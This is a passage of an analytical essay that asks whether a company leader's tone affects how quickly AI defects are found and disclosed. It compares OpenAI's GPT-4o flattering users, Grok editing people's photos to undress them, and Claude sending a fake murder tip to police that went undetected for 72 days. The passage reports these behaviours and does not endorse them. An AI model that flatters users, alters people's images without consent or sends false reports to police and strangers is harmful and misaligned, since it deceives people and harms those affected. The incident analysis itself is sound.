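Light talk does not always lead a company to conceal a defect, because OpenAI published a frank post-mortem about a week after Altman's remark. Serious talk does not guarantee quick detection either. Anthropic had been publishing sober reports on its models' misbehaviour since July and still took until late September to find the tip. These counterexamples are weak evidence about what usually happens. Even if light talk made staff at most companies somewhat less likely to report anomalies, these three episodes could look exactly as they do.

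Three cases are also far too few to separate the effect of tone from that of other differences, such as company size, the kind of problem, outside pressure and openness. Even if each of these five factors had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and three episodes can cover at most three of them.

In a small company, staff may hear the founder's views directly, so his tone could matter more. A large company has more people to search its logs, but it also has more logs and more teams that might not talk to each other.

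The kind of problem largely determined who could notice it. Anyone chatting with GPT-4o could notice the flattery, and people whose photos Grok had edited to undress them had good reason to complain. Claude's tip was a single message among many test transcripts, and the only outsiders who could have seen it used a spam filter, which may have caught it. If Altman had spoken in Anthropic's tone and Anthropic in his, users would still have spotted the flattery within days, and the tip would probably still have stayed hidden for weeks.

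All three companies were also under outside pressure, which makes it hard to credit their leaders with the changes that followed. OpenAI published its detailed post-mortem after critics complained that its first statement lacked detail. xAI reorganised after a global uproar and the loss of several founders. Anthropic was dealing with the police and with government agencies whose websites Claude had used. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

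Differences in what companies publish may distort the comparison most. The testers' unease is public only because OpenAI wrote about it. xAI may have had testers who felt just as uneasy about Grok, or none at all. Anthropic has disclosed its searches in some detail, but Rijo points out that its October report omits how many incidents it found and how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether 72 days is typical.

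Openness can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose two companies' models each send ten false messages to strangers. One company searches its logs, finds six of the messages after an average of 70 days, and publishes all six. The other never searches, so only the first has to explain a delay.
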